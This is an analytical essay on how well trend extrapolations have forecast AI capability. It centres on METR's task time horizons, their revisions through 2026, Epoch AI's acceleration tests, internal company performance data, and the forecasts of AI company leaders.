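The most accurate forecasts of AI capability have extended a recent, measured trend by a year or two. Even those have often been too low, and they fit software tasks with a clear right answer better than ordinary work. Forecasts of chips and computing power have a longer record, but anyone who uses them to predict AI capability also has to guess what AI systems will be able to do with that computing power.

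The table compares Moore's law, the law of accelerating returns and AI scaling trends with METR's time horizon, which tracks capability itself.

| | Moore's law | Law of accelerating returns | AI scaling trends | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity that forecasters extend | Components per chip | Computing per dollar | Training compute, and the loss that follows from it | Length of software task that a model can complete |
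| Data points | 5 in 1965 | 49 machines | Over 400 models for the 2022 scaling law | 12 leading models, 2019–2025 |
| Step from the curve to capability | None, because the law concerns only chips | An estimate of the brain's computing power, plus a few years for software | No reliable formula links loss to abilities | None for software tasks, but a large one for other work |
| Assumption about spending | Denser chips stay profitable to develop | Spending on computing keeps growing exponentially | Companies buy several times as much compute each year | Unstated, but spending grew fast while the trend held |
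| Who gains if people believe it | Chip makers and their suppliers | Kurzweil, as an author | AI companies and chip makers that need investors | AI companies whose models score well |
| Record so far | Nine of the ten forecast doublings by 1975, then a slower pace | Computing per dollar far below the forecast; the 2029 date is still open | Accurate for loss, but the 2018 trend in compute soon broke | Too low since 2025 |

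Scaling laws have the best record of the four, but they predict a model's loss, and nobody can yet work out a model's abilities from its loss. METR measures abilities directly, so its trend is the easiest to compare with later results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. One of the shortest of the 170 tasks, picking out a certain type of file from a list, takes three seconds. A much longer one, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast, takes eight hours. METR rates each task by the average time of the people who succeeded at it, though its researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

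AI models then attempt each task about eight times, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

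t = h / 4^(1/β)

METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap means β is about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one.

A model's success rate varies from task to task, even among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people rather than how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

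METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with 50% success. The horizons of leading models have closely followed an exponential trend, doubling about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Horizons measured at 80% success doubled at almost the same rate.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make every horizon too long or too short by the same factor of 2.3, which would leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would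 be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### The seven-month forecast and the results

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, allows a fairly clean test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out nine months earlier, and on METR's newer set of tasks it has a horizon of 60 minutes. With a doubling every seven months, the forecast for November is

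60 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 146 minutes

METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. This was 2.2 times the forecast, which was below the entire range. Over these nine months, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. The forecast's failure is less clear on METR's original tasks, where the same calculation gives 137 minutes, which is within the measured range of 110 to 1,268.

METR had also mentioned in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. According to the online essay *metr time horizons now 10x year*, only six data points supported this, so it was quite speculative. It turned out to be the better forecast:

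| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, doubling every 7 months | 2.4 hours | 8 hours |
| Forecast, doubling every 4 months | 4.8 hours | 38 hours |
| Later estimate | 5.3 hours | 30–40 hours |

The last figure is much weaker evidence than the 5.3 hours. Naam reports it in *The Real World vs the Graphs* as an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd inferred it from Anthropic's capability index instead of testing models on long tasks. It is presumably a 50% horizon.

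METR's measurements became less useful during 2026 because models were completing nearly all its tasks. In January it released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 long tasks had measured human completion times, and METR used estimates for the others. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

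Part of this apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

The February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide margin of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones. He concludes that the recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the next six months, nobody could properly check the trend against the strongest models.

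METR updated its measurements on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. That is about half the doubling time METR published in March 2025. It is somewhat longer than the 89 days in Time Horizon 1.1, but the tasks differ too much to tell whether progress has slowed. *metr time horizons now 10x year* had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

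### Forecasters who adjusted the trend

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 was too low, even though it was above the long-run trend. When she made it, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend of a little less than two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She went higher in case the faster recent pace continued, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours.

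The estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived a month later and was 12 hours, up from 5 for Opus 4.5. On the long-run trend, that increase should have taken eight or nine months, but the two models came out only two and a half months apart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12 hours literally and gave more weight to a simpler count. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

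Cotra's revised guess of more than 100 hours by the end of the year may prove too high. If Todd's estimate is right, the best available models were at 30–40 hours in November, above her first median but well below her revised one. Cotra also suspects that the measure will stop working at around this length. A one-hour programming task is hard to split, but a team can divide a project that would take one person months. A model that reliably completes two-week tasks might therefore make progress on much longer projects, with some copies managing others.

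Other forecasters overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) described having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2.3 hours on METR's original tasks and 3.6 hours on the newer ones. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, AI could by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months. The group has since changed its forecasts.

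### One trend or two?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether a single steady trend describes recent progress. It fits eight types of curve to four measures of capability. The slowest curve is a straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI tested the curves by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done for other technologies. It compared each curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

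Compared with a single straight line since 2023, progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

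AI capability has therefore not followed one steady law, even over three years. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have drawn the trend line for reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release its first one until later that year. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its new pace until methods change again, while a hyperbola implies that progress will keep accelerating.

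Forecasters have to choose how far back to look. Data since 2019 give a stable estimate of the pace, but that estimate may be out of date, while data from the last year or two reflect a change in pace sooner but cover few models. The choice matters more for longer forecasts. Over two years, time horizons grow 11-fold if they double every seven months and about 100-fold if they double every 3.6 months.

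### Test results and real work

METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people who have never seen the projects before, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. A horizon of one working day therefore does not mean that AI can do a day's work of an employee who knows the project. In an experiment with METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The AI models performed as METR would have predicted from the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'.

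METR's tasks are also unusually clear, with instructions that contain everything needed and results that software can score. METR rated the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as quickly on them as on cleaner ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these problems are so serious that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The bias could make every horizon wrong by a large factor, but it is less likely to explain why horizons keep doubling.

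Naam, writing in November 2026, compares the extrapolated horizons with records of how AI performs inside two AI companies. He finds that the horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

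OpenAI's data can also support a less pessimistic reading. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours standing for the two ranges, gives a rough idea of the horizons:

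| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest trend but faster than its original one. At 80%, it hardly grew. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but they are consistent with Naam's conclusion. Agents became much better at completing long tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones. That progress helps someone who can easily check the result, but someone who has to trust it needs more reliable agents.

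Much of the gap in task length could come from whose completion times are used. Todd's 30–40 hours is 14 to 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours in the table, and METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as experienced maintainers. At 80% success, the same adjustment still leaves a twofold to sevenfold gap for OpenAI, down from Naam's 33-fold. OpenAI's success rates are also hard to compare over time. Its staff may have given agents harder work as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on iXBT. If so, the rates understate the progress.

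Work that depends on judgment is further behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work in METR's November update. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

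Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) reports that none of them, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's trend has therefore been a fairly good forecast of how models do on tasks like METR's, but nobody has shown that it forecasts when models will replace employees.

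### What company leaders forecast

People who run AI companies can influence whether their own forecasts come true, although the extent varies.

**Falling costs.** Sam Altman's claim in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year looks roughly right. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and chips deliver 41% more computing per dollar, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of

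6 × 1.41 ≈ 8.5

This is the cost of training a model, while Altman forecast the price of using one, so it can only be used to check roughly how large his figure should be. OpenAI could meet the forecast for a while by accepting lower profits, but not for long without cutting its costs, and it does not control its competitors' costs.

Bills also don't necessarily shrink when the same ability gets cheaper. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. For the top tenth of researchers by usage, the figure was at least $23,000.

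**Code written by AI.** In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. He was right about the direction but too early. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. That was over a year after his deadline for 90%, and an AI developer probably uses AI for more of its code than most companies do. Amodei could make his forecast come true inside Anthropic by having engineers use its models for nearly everything, but not in the rest of the software industry. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of what AI can do alone, since people may still plan and correct that code.

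In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. A month after that date, its agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI's staff say that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one pretraining researcher credited an agent with important suggestions. Interns don't usually supply a project's main ideas either, so the goal was arguably met in part. A stricter reading of the goal would require an intern to finish more than half of its afternoon's tasks. Research staff evidently found the agents very useful. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's members to keep the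 agents for three months.

OpenAI had more control over this outcome than Altman had over costs in general or Amodei over other companies' code. It could assign researchers and compute to the project, choose the agents' tasks, and decide what counted as an intern. The goal resembles the chip industry's roadmap more than an outsider's prediction. Reaching such a goal is better evidence of how well a company can plan than of how well anyone can forecast AI.

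### Accuracy and cause

As with Moore's law, an accurate forecast does not show why a trend holds. If time horizons keep doubling only because companies expect them to and buy far more compute every year, an extrapolation will work until companies stop increasing their spending, and its earlier accuracy will not help anyone predict when that will happen.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* suggests that METR's chart already contributes to the trend it measures. It compares the chart to Moore's law and reports that AI companies have competed for higher time horizons and spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of continuing the curve. METR has little to gain from a steep curve, since private philanthropies provide most of its money, although AI companies give it free computing credits. But the companies would probably have spent heavily even without the chart, because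 they also had customers to serve and rivals to compete with.

Results since March 2025 count against a simple version of self-fulfilment, in which companies aim for the published rate and reach it. METR had published a doubling time of seven months, and progress has since been nearly twice as fast. Chip makers also beat their three-year cycle once they recognised it. But some investors and companies may have expected the faster pace all along. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but their finding does not show why the company spent more.

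Forecasts for month-long tasks depend on future spending. In 2025 METR extrapolated that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon starts from Todd's 30–40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in the summer of 2027. Whitfill and colleagues calculated that a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth would delay the same milestone from 2029 to 2033. We can't estimate the size of such a delay from the trend so far, because the leading companies' compute has grown rapidly throughout the period METR's data cover.
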